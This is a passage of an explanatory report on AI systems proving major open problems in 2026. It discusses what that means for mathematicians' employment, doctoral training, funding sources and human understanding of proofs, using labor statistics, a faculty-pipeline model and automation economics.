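# AI and the Mathematics Profession: Jobs, Training and Human Understanding When Proofs Are Automated

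## What AI can now prove, and what the worry about mathematicians claims

Research mathematicians try to find out which mathematical statements are true, and why. Many of them hold university posts, and the achievement they have long admired most is answering a question that others had tried and failed to answer. In 2026 AI systems began to answer such questions in large numbers, settling dozens of long-standing problems between May and November. These included the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

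Many mathematicians saw this as a threat, but they disagree about what it threatens. Some fear for jobs. Others fear that people will stop understanding a subject that machines advance without them, or that whoever owns the best models will control its most advanced research. These fears tend to appear together in one interview or blog post, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

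### Theorems, proofs and open problems

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A proof is an argument that leads, one justified step at a time, from things mathematicians already accept to that statement. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers fits in a few lines. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, the result isn't divisible by any prime on the list, because each division leaves a remainder of one. But every whole number above one has a prime divisor, so the result must be divisible by a prime missing from the list. Therefore no finite list can contain every prime. Anyone who follows this proof learns both that the statement is true and why.

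An open problem is a mathematical question that nobody has answered. Many are conjectures, statements that somebody believes but cannot prove. Settling a conjecture may require a proof or only a counterexample, a single case in which the statement fails. Some problems carry far more prestige than others. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each.

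Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose for one another and skip whatever a trained reader can fill in. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such proofs often contain gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes. A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. The most important such language here is Lean. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura released it as open-source code in 2013, and for several years only one other person, a student, contributed to it. Lean drew much wider notice in 2021, when the eminent mathematician Peter Scholze asked its users to check a complicated new proof. Those users also maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

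A formal proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning. People still have to confirm that the statement in the Lean file is the one mathematicians had in mind, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes. A Lean file can also be correct in every line but so hard to read that a person learns nothing from it.

Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. Mathematicians also lecture, supervise doctoral students and referee papers, which means checking, usually without pay, whether a colleague's work is correct and worth publishing. They give talks and write survey articles to explain results, their own or others', to people who might use them. They also have to decide which problems are worth working on. Lauren Williams of Harvard told the Washington Post's Carolyn Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*,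 that outsiders imagine mathematicians drawing a conjecture from a box and trying to prove it. Williams said a geologist could ask for the average color of a rock on earth, but that question probably wouldn't be interesting.

Still, the profession does not reward these tasks equally. In *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Howlett (2026) described three AI results from the summer and remarked that, a few months earlier, any one of them would have won a young mathematician a coveted tenure-track job. AI took over the task that careers depend on most, which explains much of the alarm.

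### From the First Proof test to the summer's results

Companies choose which successes to announce, so the most informative early test came from mathematicians. The First Proof project collected research problems that its members had solved but never published, so no model could have learned the answers from existing text. Lauren Williams informally estimated that AI systems solved between six and eight of the first ten problems in early 2026. In June, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a second batch. Johnson reported that for seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four AI systems tested produced a correct solution. This is a combined score, so any single system solved at most seven. The graders found some solutions flawless and others in need of minor revision, while some failed. Martin Hairer, who holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, complained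 that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself an AI proof is right.

OpenAI had already announced in May that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He proposed an upper limit and offered $300, later $500, to anyone who could settle the question. The model showed that some arrangements of points exceed that limit. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that nobody had tuned the model for mathematics.

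In July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are formulas that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. It held that if such a map passes a certain test based on its rates of change, another polynomial map always reverses it. The counterexample is in three dimensions and is short enough to fit in a tweet. According to Howlett, it came only days before the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, where Terence Tao of UCLA, probably the best-known living mathematician, spoke on July 24 of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices."

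A week later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten results that each solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. The results covered high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory and several other fields. This breadth mattered as much as any single result, because mathematicians could no longer assume that AI was strong only in fields other than their own.

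### What AI proved about Navier–Stokes, and who proved it

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The Millennium problem asks whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity (also called blow-up), a point where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth motion out, so blow-up would have to happen despite it. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity.

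Press accounts of the past autumn often treat four separate results as one. The results differ in whether the fluid has viscosity and whether an outside force acts on it.

| | With a smooth outside force | With no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (no viscosity) | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, September 7 | OpenAI, September 8; human-readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, November 20 |
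| Navier–Stokes (with viscosity) | OpenAI, September 8 | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 20 |

The Clay Institute's official wording contains four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them resolves the problem. Under A and B, a fluid with no force on it always stays smooth. Under C and D, smoothness can fail, and the solver may choose a smooth force to apply. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves C and D. In its proof, the fluid begins at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inward and stretches until the velocity becomes infinite, while the total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents, running simultaneously on an unreleased model, found the argument roughly 88 hours after the first one started. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

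Both OpenAI and the rival pair, Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge of Anthropic, built on a strategy of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine, the two Spanish mathematicians stacked an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the combination developed a singularity. But the combined force was rough, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. The AI-assisted teams found a way to make it smooth. Who learned what from whom in the last days before the announcements is still disputed. OpenAI concedes that the pair proved the forced Euler result first, and it began its own effort after hearing rumors of their work.

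C and D do not settle whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which Scientific American describes as an often-overlooked piece of the equations. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved on November 20 that it can, with heavy use of AI and a check in Lean. Since zero counts as a smooth force, blow-up without a force implies blow-up with one, but the reverse does not hold. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the November theorem stronger in this sense. The method was also different. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof first builds an approximate numerical solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then shows rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby.

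### The October release and the Riemann hypothesis

On October 6, OpenAI announced the release of hundreds of results at once in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Reported numbers differ because people count different things. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups, and about 4,000 problems posed to the model.

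Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. Of the 372 problems, 63 percent had full solutions and another 27 percent had solutions in special cases. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42 percent of the problems. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, a rate the reviewers thought normal for frontier mathematics. They very roughly estimated the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, far less than the millions spent on Navier–Stokes a month before. But the model fully solved only about 234 of the 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, a success rate of about 6 percent.

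Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from mathematicians that show how the release looked to specialists. Roman Sauer recognized a trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he would have thought could not be further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with a stranger object from another field, and its usefulness had surprised him a few times before. Tim Santens singled out the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, as something he had considered "complete science fiction." Experts had worked through its proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

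A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Primes thin out as numbers grow, but irregularly. Bernhard Riemann discovered that their pattern is connected to a function now known as the Riemann zeta function (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The hypothesis is that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. It follows that the usual estimate of how many primes there are below a given number is about as accurate as it could be. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions.

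Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper in English. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, based on four checks. Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

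The theorem is certain, but almost nobody can explain it yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050, and a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction, had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

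### Counting the solved problems

Individual successes don't show how often problems are being solved, so a few people have tried to count. A writer who goes by djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year produced four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which is evidence against the common guess that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The October release is consistent with this, since Leech and colleagues found counterexamples in only 78 of its 372 problems.

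Ranking problems by mentions follows a rule, which leaves less room for picking ones that make AI look good. But it favors famous questions over technical ones that specialists may care about more, and it gives the Riemann hypothesis no more weight than the hundredth problem on the list. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), written in August, before the largest results, called the rate at which problems disappear from such lists a crude metric. It also found the value of AI's contributions hard to quantify, even though submissions to the preprint server arXiv had doubled in some areas within a year. The metric is good enough here, because a quirk of the ranking does not explain a jump from four solved problems in a record year to 32 in half a year. But it counts only answers, so other data would be needed to measure how many mathematicians have work or how many people understand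 the answers.

### Three claims that can be true or false separately

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Human mathematicians, he added, are "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). Events since then make this hard to dispute. But the claim is about who proves theorems, and a person can accept it and still reject every prediction that people draw from it. Aaronson himself did not conclude that people should leave the subject to machines. A month later, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the post that gave the upheaval its nickname, he argued for keeping human understanding at the center of mathematics.

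The predictions are that fewer people will earn a living from mathematics, that humans will understand less of it, and that advanced mathematics will become harder to access. One could come true without the others. Universities might keep paying mathematicians to teach calculus while nobody reads the new proofs, so the profession would survive but understanding would decline. Or the profession might halve while AI tutors make modern geometry accessible to anyone with a phone. Some people think the loss of jobs would itself reduce understanding, because fewer trained people would be left to carry the knowledge, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

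The first worry is about jobs. Ken Ono, who left academia for the startup Axiom Math, told a room of Berkeley students and professors in September that the students might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist." Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch disagree and think AI will reorient the profession, not make it obsolete. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University, shares their view and expects more emphasis on setting directions and judging ideas. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not settle the disagreement, because it would not itself eliminate any jobs. A lasting fall in paid positions, advertised openings or funded doctoral places would support Ono's warning if it were steeper than in neighboring subjects that draw on the same university budgets and have been less affected by AI. The comparison is needed because mathematics departments also shrink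 when money is short. Steady or rising numbers would count against Ono, even if mathematicians' daily work changed considerably.

A weak form of the claim about understanding is almost certainly true already. Humans understand a smaller share of what has been proved than they did in April, because of 17 million lines of Lean, though nobody lost any knowledge. The claim worth testing is that people will come to understand less than they do today. Signs of this would be whole topics on which no living person can answer an expert's questions, or formal proofs that still have no readable account years after a computer verified them. Steady digestion would be a sign against it. Tao uses "digestion" for the work of turning a verified proof into something the community understands, through talks, simplifications, surveys and textbooks. He wants mathematicians to give more credit for this work and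 less for being first to a proof.

Mathematicians have begun to digest AI-written proofs into forms people can understand. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof from the Euler project "the most horrendous I have ever read," but by November he and his co-authors had a human-readable proof of the harder, unforced result. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so a file that nobody understands is not a proof, and mathematics is not under threat. Their definition may settle what to call Alpöge's file, but it does not help predict whether more or fewer people will understand number theory in twenty years.

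The claim about access concerns people who want to learn, check or use advanced mathematics without a strong department nearby, such as a student, an engineer who needs a theorem, or a researcher at a poor university. Their access gets worse if the best models stay inside companies, if prices rise, or if the people who used to answer questions are no longer there. It gets better if they can get a correct proof and a patient explanation for a few dollars. The first signs are mixed. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a model that outsiders could not use, but it has also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester writes that AI is helping people "to more fully explore the cathedral of mathematics." Prices and release policies are easy to track, but the claim also depends on whether people can judge and use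 the answers they get, which is harder to find out.

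## Who employs mathematicians and what pays for them

Ono's warning is about paid jobs, and hardly any mathematicians are paid per theorem. Most research mathematicians work at universities, which get much of their money from teaching. Whether automated proofs lead to job losses therefore depends on which jobs exist, who funds them, and what the funders think they are paying for. The figures that follow are for the United States.

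### The posts

A research career starts with a doctorate. American doctoral students are usually also junior employees, who get free tuition and a stipend for teaching or doing research. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, surveys people as they finish their doctorates. Its *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients* reports that universities awarded 2,004 doctorates in the field in 2024, of which 921 were in mathematics proper, 641 in statistics and 442 in applied mathematics. The median graduate in mathematics proper finished 5.8 years after starting the program, and 95 percent had received tuition remission. A student who enters in the autumn of 2027 will typically look for a job in 2033, and nobody can predict what hiring will look like by then.

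Many new PhDs then take a postdoc, a temporary research job that usually lasts two or three years. NCSES's *Distribution of graduate students, postdoctoral appointees, and doctorate-holding nonfaculty researchers* lists 1,238 postdocs in mathematics and statistics in 2024, compared with 14,031 doctoral students. The next step is the tenure track, where an assistant professor has up to about seven years to earn tenure. The university cannot dismiss tenured faculty without just cause. But 41 percent of full-time faculty across all subjects were neither tenured nor on the tenure track in 2024–25, according to the teachers' union NEA (2026).

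The number of mathematicians in faculty posts depends on who counts as a mathematician. The American Mathematical Society's (AMS) *Fall 2018 Departmental Profile Report*, by Golbeck, Barr and Rose, estimated that mathematics and statistics departments had 25,875 full-time faculty. About 9,000 of them worked in mathematics departments that award doctorates. Another 37 percent were in departments whose highest degree is a bachelor's, and 16 percent were in departments whose highest degree is a master's. So more than half worked in departments with no doctoral students to supervise, where teaching usually takes up more of the job.

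Federal employment figures are newer but broader. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Postsecondary Teachers* gives 57,100 jobs for teachers of mathematical science in 2025, including part-time and community college jobs. Two-year colleges employed a large share of these teachers, 17,210 of 48,230, in the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. The bureau projects 58,100 jobs in 2035, a rise of 2 percent, compared with 7 percent for college teachers of all subjects, and says growth at public institutions will depend on state and local budgets. These figures are useful for tracking teaching jobs, but they could hold steady even if research posts disappeared.

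Outside universities, the job title "mathematician" is rare. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians*, only about 2,400 people held it in 2024, half of them in the federal government. Far more people with mathematics doctorates work under other titles. NCSES found that 350 new doctorate recipients in mathematics and statistics had lined up a US job other than a postdoc in 2004, 256 of them with academic employers. By 2024 the total had grown to 675, but only 260 were going to academic employers. The number going elsewhere had risen from 94 to 415. Some of the 415 became statisticians, an occupation with about 32,200 jobs, but the 2,400 mathematician jobs could not have absorbed many of the rest.

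Even before AI, therefore, only a minority of people with mathematics doctorates got the academic career that people now fear losing. In a published conversation with fellow mathematician Thomas Koberda, Alex Kontorovich says that most never became tenured professors, and that many of those who left earned much more than the professors who spoke of them as having failed (Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*). The job market had also begun to weaken before AI could prove much. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of new doctors in mathematics and statistics with a definite job or postdoc fell by six percentage points, according to NCSES. The share fell by the same amount in the physical sciences, so the cause is probably not specific to mathematics.

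### Teaching, grants, endowments and employers

Teaching pays for most doctoral students in mathematics. Teaching assistantships were the main source of support for 63 percent of 2024 doctoral graduates in mathematics and statistics, by their own account. In engineering, 61 percent relied mainly on research assistantships or traineeships, which usually depend on a professor's grants. An engineering professor who loses a grant may have to turn students away, whereas a mathematics department is more likely to lose doctoral places when fewer undergraduates need someone to run their calculus sections.

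Teaching also supports the faculty, through tuition and, at public universities, state budgets. Some of this teaching is for mathematics majors, and much of the rest consists of service courses in calculus, linear algebra or statistics for future engineers, economists and programmers. Grants typically pay for postdocs, summer salaries, travel and some relief from teaching, so they affect how much research a department does more than whether it exists. Endowments are invested gifts whose returns pay for particular things, such as a named professorship. Companies and government agencies pay their own mathematicians directly, and often pay more than universities do. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median salary for people with the job title "mathematician" was $132,420 in the federal government and $62,090 at state colleges and universities.

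Public research money did a lot to build the present system. *Lessons from Chess* (Leykekhman, 2026) traces its growth to the Cold War, when governments spent heavily on basic science. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 supported mathematics education and paid for graduate fellowships. The number of US institutions awarding mathematics doctorates rose from 71 in the early 1950s to 159 in the early 1970s, and the number of doctorates in mathematics and statistics rose from 160 in 1949–50 to about 2,000 in 2019–20. The timing fits this account, but universities were also enrolling far more undergraduates in the postwar decades and needed people to teach them, and the two causes can't be separated using the totals alone.

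Leykekhman thinks funding for pure mathematics will soon be harder to justify. Mathematicians have often argued that if even 1 percent of their research proves useful, it pays for everything else, a claim he calls unsupported. They could also point to papers, books and citations as a product, but now almost anyone can produce papers with AI. He is much less worried about applied mathematics, because hard real-world problems stay hard and solving one allows work on a more realistic version. He suggests that education could become more important as research becomes less so.

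Kontorovich goes further and supposes, for the sake of argument, that all outside research funding ends. He still expects universities to employ mathematicians, because students will pay tuition to learn from people who understand the subject. Koberda fears that universities will decide they don't need mathematicians as teachers either. He mentions that the University of Chicago considered replacing large parts of its foreign-language instruction with ChatGPT, though it seems not to have done so. Kontorovich replies that universities that keep their mathematicians will do better over time, as long as not every university drops them at once. But he concedes that the results may take decades to show, and Koberda answers that decades may be long enough to break the chain in which each generation of mathematicians trains the next.

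Because they disagree, tuition is the more important source of money to examine. A department can survive a bad decade for grants if enrollment stays high, but it would find a collapse in enrollment much harder to survive.

### Avigad's warning about the classroom

Jeremy Avigad directs an institute, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that helps mathematicians adopt computer reasoning tools. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, written in March before the summer's results, Avigad (2026) wrote that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can, and asked why academic mathematicians have jobs at all. His two reasons involved teaching rather than society's demand for more theorems. Some students enjoy mathematics enough to major in it and have parents willing to support them. The more substantial reason was that mathematicians teach service courses for fields that industry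 and government support well, such as engineering, business and computer science.

Avigad thinks AI threatens mathematics departments' teaching, and therefore their income, as well as their work proving theorems. Students may enjoy mathematics less once doing it means querying a model, which would mean fewer majors. In service courses, AI can already do the kind of homework that departments have assigned for decades. Departments can give exams in class instead, but these test students without tools they will have throughout their careers. He argues that engineers will need to solve problems with AI, so courses that don't teach this aren't training engineers, and engineering departments will stop asking for them. He doesn't expect demand to disappear right away, but he warns that departments will find it hard to recover once it collapses.

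Colleagues often tell Avigad that chess still has professionals, although computers play far better than people. He finds little comfort in this, because schools don't require children to play chess from kindergarten to graduation and few people can make a living as chess tutors. If enjoyment were the best remaining argument for teaching mathematics, it would have to compete for money with music and art, which struggle for support.

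The argument is convincing about where the risk lies but weaker as a prediction, because the last step, from AI that does the homework to engineering departments that no longer want the course, leaves out what the course is for. An engineer who asks a model for the stress on a beam still has to notice when the answer is absurd or when the question left something out. That may take as much mathematics as before, or more, though perhaps taught through different exercises. Engineering departments could also decide to teach this material themselves, in which case students would learn just as much mathematics but the mathematics department would lose the money. Avigad himself thinks the outcome is still open, and urges mathematicians to take charge of the technology and work out how to teach with it.

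Avigad's warning also doesn't depend on any of the famous proofs. A model that can do calculus homework threatens service courses even if it can't do research mathematics, and such models existed well before 2026. If enrolment in these courses falls, departments may shrink for reasons that have little to do with research. Data on service-course enrolment and on what other departments require of their majors would help test the warning, but he gives no figures for either.

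### How much endowments and inertia protect

In *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are more hopeful about funding. Endowments given specifically for academic mathematics support what they call a noticeable share of positions, and universities generally cannot spend this money on anything else. The educational system also changes slowly. Universities still teach in person, even though students have had excellent free textbooks and recorded lectures for years and, more recently, AI tutors. They conclude that universities don't simply choose the cheapest way to deliver information, and that people, being social, will go on wanting human teachers.

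Restricted gifts give good protection to the posts they cover. A dean can't use the money from an empty endowed chair to hire a computer scientist, so there is little reason to leave it empty. But Etingof and Gerovitch don't say how many posts this applies to, and claim only "some degree of institutional stability." Endowment money is also much more plentiful at universities like theirs than at community colleges or regional state universities, where many of the teachers work. Even at MIT, it doesn't protect everyone. The cost of graduate students and postdocs there has risen by about 50 percent in ten years, well ahead of inflation, and funding has not kept up (MIT Faculty Newsletter, 2026), so a university can take fewer students even when its professorships are safe.

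Recorded lectures did not empty lecture halls, which supports the argument from inertia. However, AI tutors can answer a student's question or find the mistake in the third line of a calculation, which recordings can't do. AI tutors are also much newer, so their failure to change universities so far is weaker evidence for inertia.

Inertia may also preserve the courses without preserving research jobs. A university can keep teaching calculus by hiring lecturers on short contracts with no research time, which was common well before AI. In 2018–19, mathematics departments were recruiting for 884 full-time posts off the tenure track and 794 on it, according to *AMS's Mathematical and Statistical Sciences Annual Survey (2022)*. A new PhD who hopes to do research needs one of the tenure-track posts. Etingof and Gerovitch say only that inertia should help sustain teaching positions, and they are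 probably right about that for some years.

### Why a hiring cut reaches the young first

Tenure and inertia mainly protect people who already have posts. *A Discrete—Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2026) helps to show what this means for everyone else. It divides the academic population into undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and faculty, and follows how many people move between the groups each year.

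Let F be the number of faculty and a the fraction who retire or leave in a year. The number of vacancies is then

V = aF.

If C is the number of candidates, the number of hires is

H = min(V, C),

the smaller of the two. Next year's faculty is this year's, minus the people who left, plus the hires. Babasola and colleagues set a at 3 percent, which corresponds to an average career of about 33 years.

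When candidates outnumber vacancies, as they have for a long time, H equals V. Each departing professor makes room for exactly one new one, so the faculty stays the same size however many doctorates universities award. In the simulations, additional candidates piled up as postdocs, and the number of candidates per opening rose. Awarding fewer degrees reduced the crowding but did not remove it, because slow faculty turnover was causing it.

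The rule assumes that universities refill every vacancy, but a shock to funding would change that. The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume 20,000 faculty, a round figure somewhat below the AMS count, of whom 3 percent leave each year. That creates 600 vacancies in the first year. If universities refill only half of them, the faculty shrinks by 300, or 1.5 percent. If this continues each year, the faculty falls to 20,000 × 0.985¹⁰, or about 17,200, after ten years.

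| Share of vacancies refilled | Hires in the first year | Hires over ten years | Faculty after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Half | 300 | about 2,800 | about 17,200 |
| None | 0 | 0 | about 14,700 |

If entry to the profession halved, the faculty would shrink by 14 percent in a decade and take about 46 years to halve. Even if departments hired nobody for ten years, nearly three quarters of the posts would still be filled. The remaining faculty would be older, which is close to the future Leykekhman dreads, with leading departments "full of old people working on problems nobody cares about."

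Universities have good reasons to save money this way. Dismissing tenured professors is difficult and public, but universities can leave a post empty or let a postdoc's contract run out without dismissing anyone. Departments can also admit fewer doctoral students from one year to the next, but that does little for people already in the system. A mathematics doctorate takes almost six years, so most of those who will graduate before 2032 have already started, and they will keep graduating at the old rate after the openings have halved. With 2,000 new PhDs a year, the illustration has about three for each vacancy before the cut and almost seven after it. The real ratio would differ, since many graduates don't want academic jobs and some candidates come from abroad, but it would also rise.

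The 3 percent rate is plausible. The AMS recruitment figures include 945 tenure-track posts, counting those in statistics, which is between 3 and 4 percent of the full-time faculty the AMS counted for fall 2018. The comparison is rough because some searches fail and others only move a professor from one university to another.

The postdoc numbers in the model are less believable. In the model, 45 percent of people who complete a graduate degree enter a postdoc, but Babasola and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of those degrees are master's degrees, and a postdoc requires a doctorate. At 2,000 doctorates a year, the model would produce roughly 4,500 new postdocs annually, more than three times the 1,238 that NCSES counted in total. The model therefore greatly exaggerates the queue, but its result about hiring still holds because H equals V however large the surplus of candidates is.

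Babasola and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They did not fit the model to workforce data, and they treat all institutions alike, so a community college and Princeton have the same rate of turnover. They also keep the exit rate constant, although AI could raise or lower it. Discouraged professors might retire early and open up posts, while others might stay on because AI makes research more enjoyable or because they are worried about money. The equations leave out layoffs and department closures, either of which would make the faculty shrink much faster than in the table. They also leave out students who see the openings disappear and choose another career, which would shorten the queue after some years.

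The illustration's largest omission is the reason a university would refill a post or leave it empty. The share of one half is an assumption. In practice it would depend on enrolment, budgets and whether the people in charge still see a use for a mathematician once AI can produce proofs easily.

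## When cheaper proofs raise or lower the demand for mathematicians

If AI does most of the proving and a university wants a fixed number of theorems, its mathematics department needs fewer people, and a dean may decide not to refill a post. But when something gets cheaper, buyers often want more of it, sometimes so much more that the people who make it have more work than before. Whether this happens in mathematics depends on what mathematicians do besides proving theorems, who pays for that work, and whether AI learns to do it too.

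### Tasks and jobs

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that takes over one of them doesn't necessarily eliminate the job. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) builds its model on this point. Workers or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper, and automation moves tasks from workers to machines. This lowers the demand for labor (the displacement effect). It also makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it and producers need more labor for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect). New tasks can also appear in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect). One such task in mathematics, which hardly existed ten years ago, is checking that the statement in a Lean file is the one people care about.

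According to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, automation always reduces labor's share of output but can raise or lower the demand for labor. Mathematicians could therefore contribute less to each theorem while universities employ more of them, so a count of the problems AI has solved can't predict employment. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) similarly argues that, in organizations generally, the effect on jobs can't be inferred from a machine's productivity alone.

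A tool substitutes for workers if it lowers demand for their labor, and complements them if it raises that demand. New tasks do not always arrive in time to make up for those lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades, and found that automation had displaced workers from existing tasks faster while the creation of new tasks for them had weakened.

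### A result that takes 100 hours

Suppose a publishable result takes 100 hours of a mathematician's time, with 60 spent on the proof and 40 on choosing the question, reading, checking and writing. If AI does the proof for free, and the cost of a result is proportional to the hours people spend on it, the cost falls to 40 percent of what it was.

The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity wanted when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, the quantity wanted is proportional to the price raised to the power −e, so here it rises by a factor of 0.4^(−e). Each result needs only 0.4 times as many human hours as before. Total human hours therefore change by the factor

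0.4 × 0.4^(−e) = 0.4^(1−e).

The table starts from 100 results a year, which used to take 10,000 hours.

| Elasticity e | Results per year | Human hours per year | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 | about 6,300 | × 0.63 |
| 1 | 250 | 10,000 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | 395 | about 15,800 | × 1.58 |

AI does the same work in all three rows, but human work falls by more than a third with an elasticity of 0.5 and grows by more than half with an elasticity of 1.5. We can't tell which row applies from AI's abilities alone.

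Other industries show that the bottom row is possible. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of the research, describes evidence that consumer demand did much to restore employment in steel, textiles and car making after machines had displaced workers. But *Automation and Taxation* (2021) explains that lower prices and higher incomes can also create jobs in other industries by enlarging them. If cheap proofs led engineering firms to hire more engineers, workers as a whole would gain, but mathematics departments might not.

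Theorems have no market price, so nobody can estimate e for mathematics the way economists do for cloth. The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in American departments in the 1990s gives some indirect evidence, though it suddenly increased the supply of mathematicians rather than of proofs. The bottom row also requires somebody to pay for 5,800 additional hours, and where enrollment determines how many posts a department has, a high elasticity may change how its members use their research time without creating any new posts.

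### Computing bills and the other 40 hours

The example assumed that AI is free. Suppose instead that the computing for each result costs as much as 20 hours of a mathematician's time. A result then costs 60 percent of the old price, and a third of that goes to whoever runs the computers.

A grant agency with a fixed budget spends the same total whatever a result costs, so its elasticity of demand is exactly one. If AI were free, the agency would still fund 10,000 human hours. With the computing bill, the same budget pays for about 167 results and 6,700 human hours, so human work falls by a third even though research output rises by two thirds. If the budget can grow, hours change by a factor of 0.4 × 0.6^(−e), where e is the elasticity, and they fall unless e is at least about 1.8. At an elasticity of 1.5, which raised hours in the table, they now fall by 14 percent.

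The figure of 20 hours is plausible for an ordinary result. At $40,000 for a 2,000-hour year, 20 hours cost $400, which falls within Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result for OpenAI's October release. For Navier–Stokes, $400 is thousands of times too low. Prices may well fall, which would support the optimists' case.

The optimistic case also requires people to keep doing the other 40 hours of work. If AI takes over more of the job while the computing bill stays at the equivalent of 20 hours and the elasticity stays at 1.5, total human work falls to 61 percent of its pre-AI level when 10 human hours per result remain, and to about 10 percent when one hour remains. If no human hours remain, total human work is zero, however many results people want. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) finds the same end point in simulations of the task model,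 where labor's share of income falls steadily as automation spreads and labor collapses once machines can do every task.

A period in which AI helps mathematicians get more done is not evidence that the next period will be similar. AI can create jobs when it cuts the human time needed for a proof from 100 hours to 40, but it destroys them when it cuts that time to zero. Under the solved assumption, that AI alone can solve any problem a human with AI can, people would work on results only because someone valued having a person do the work.

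### The case for expansion

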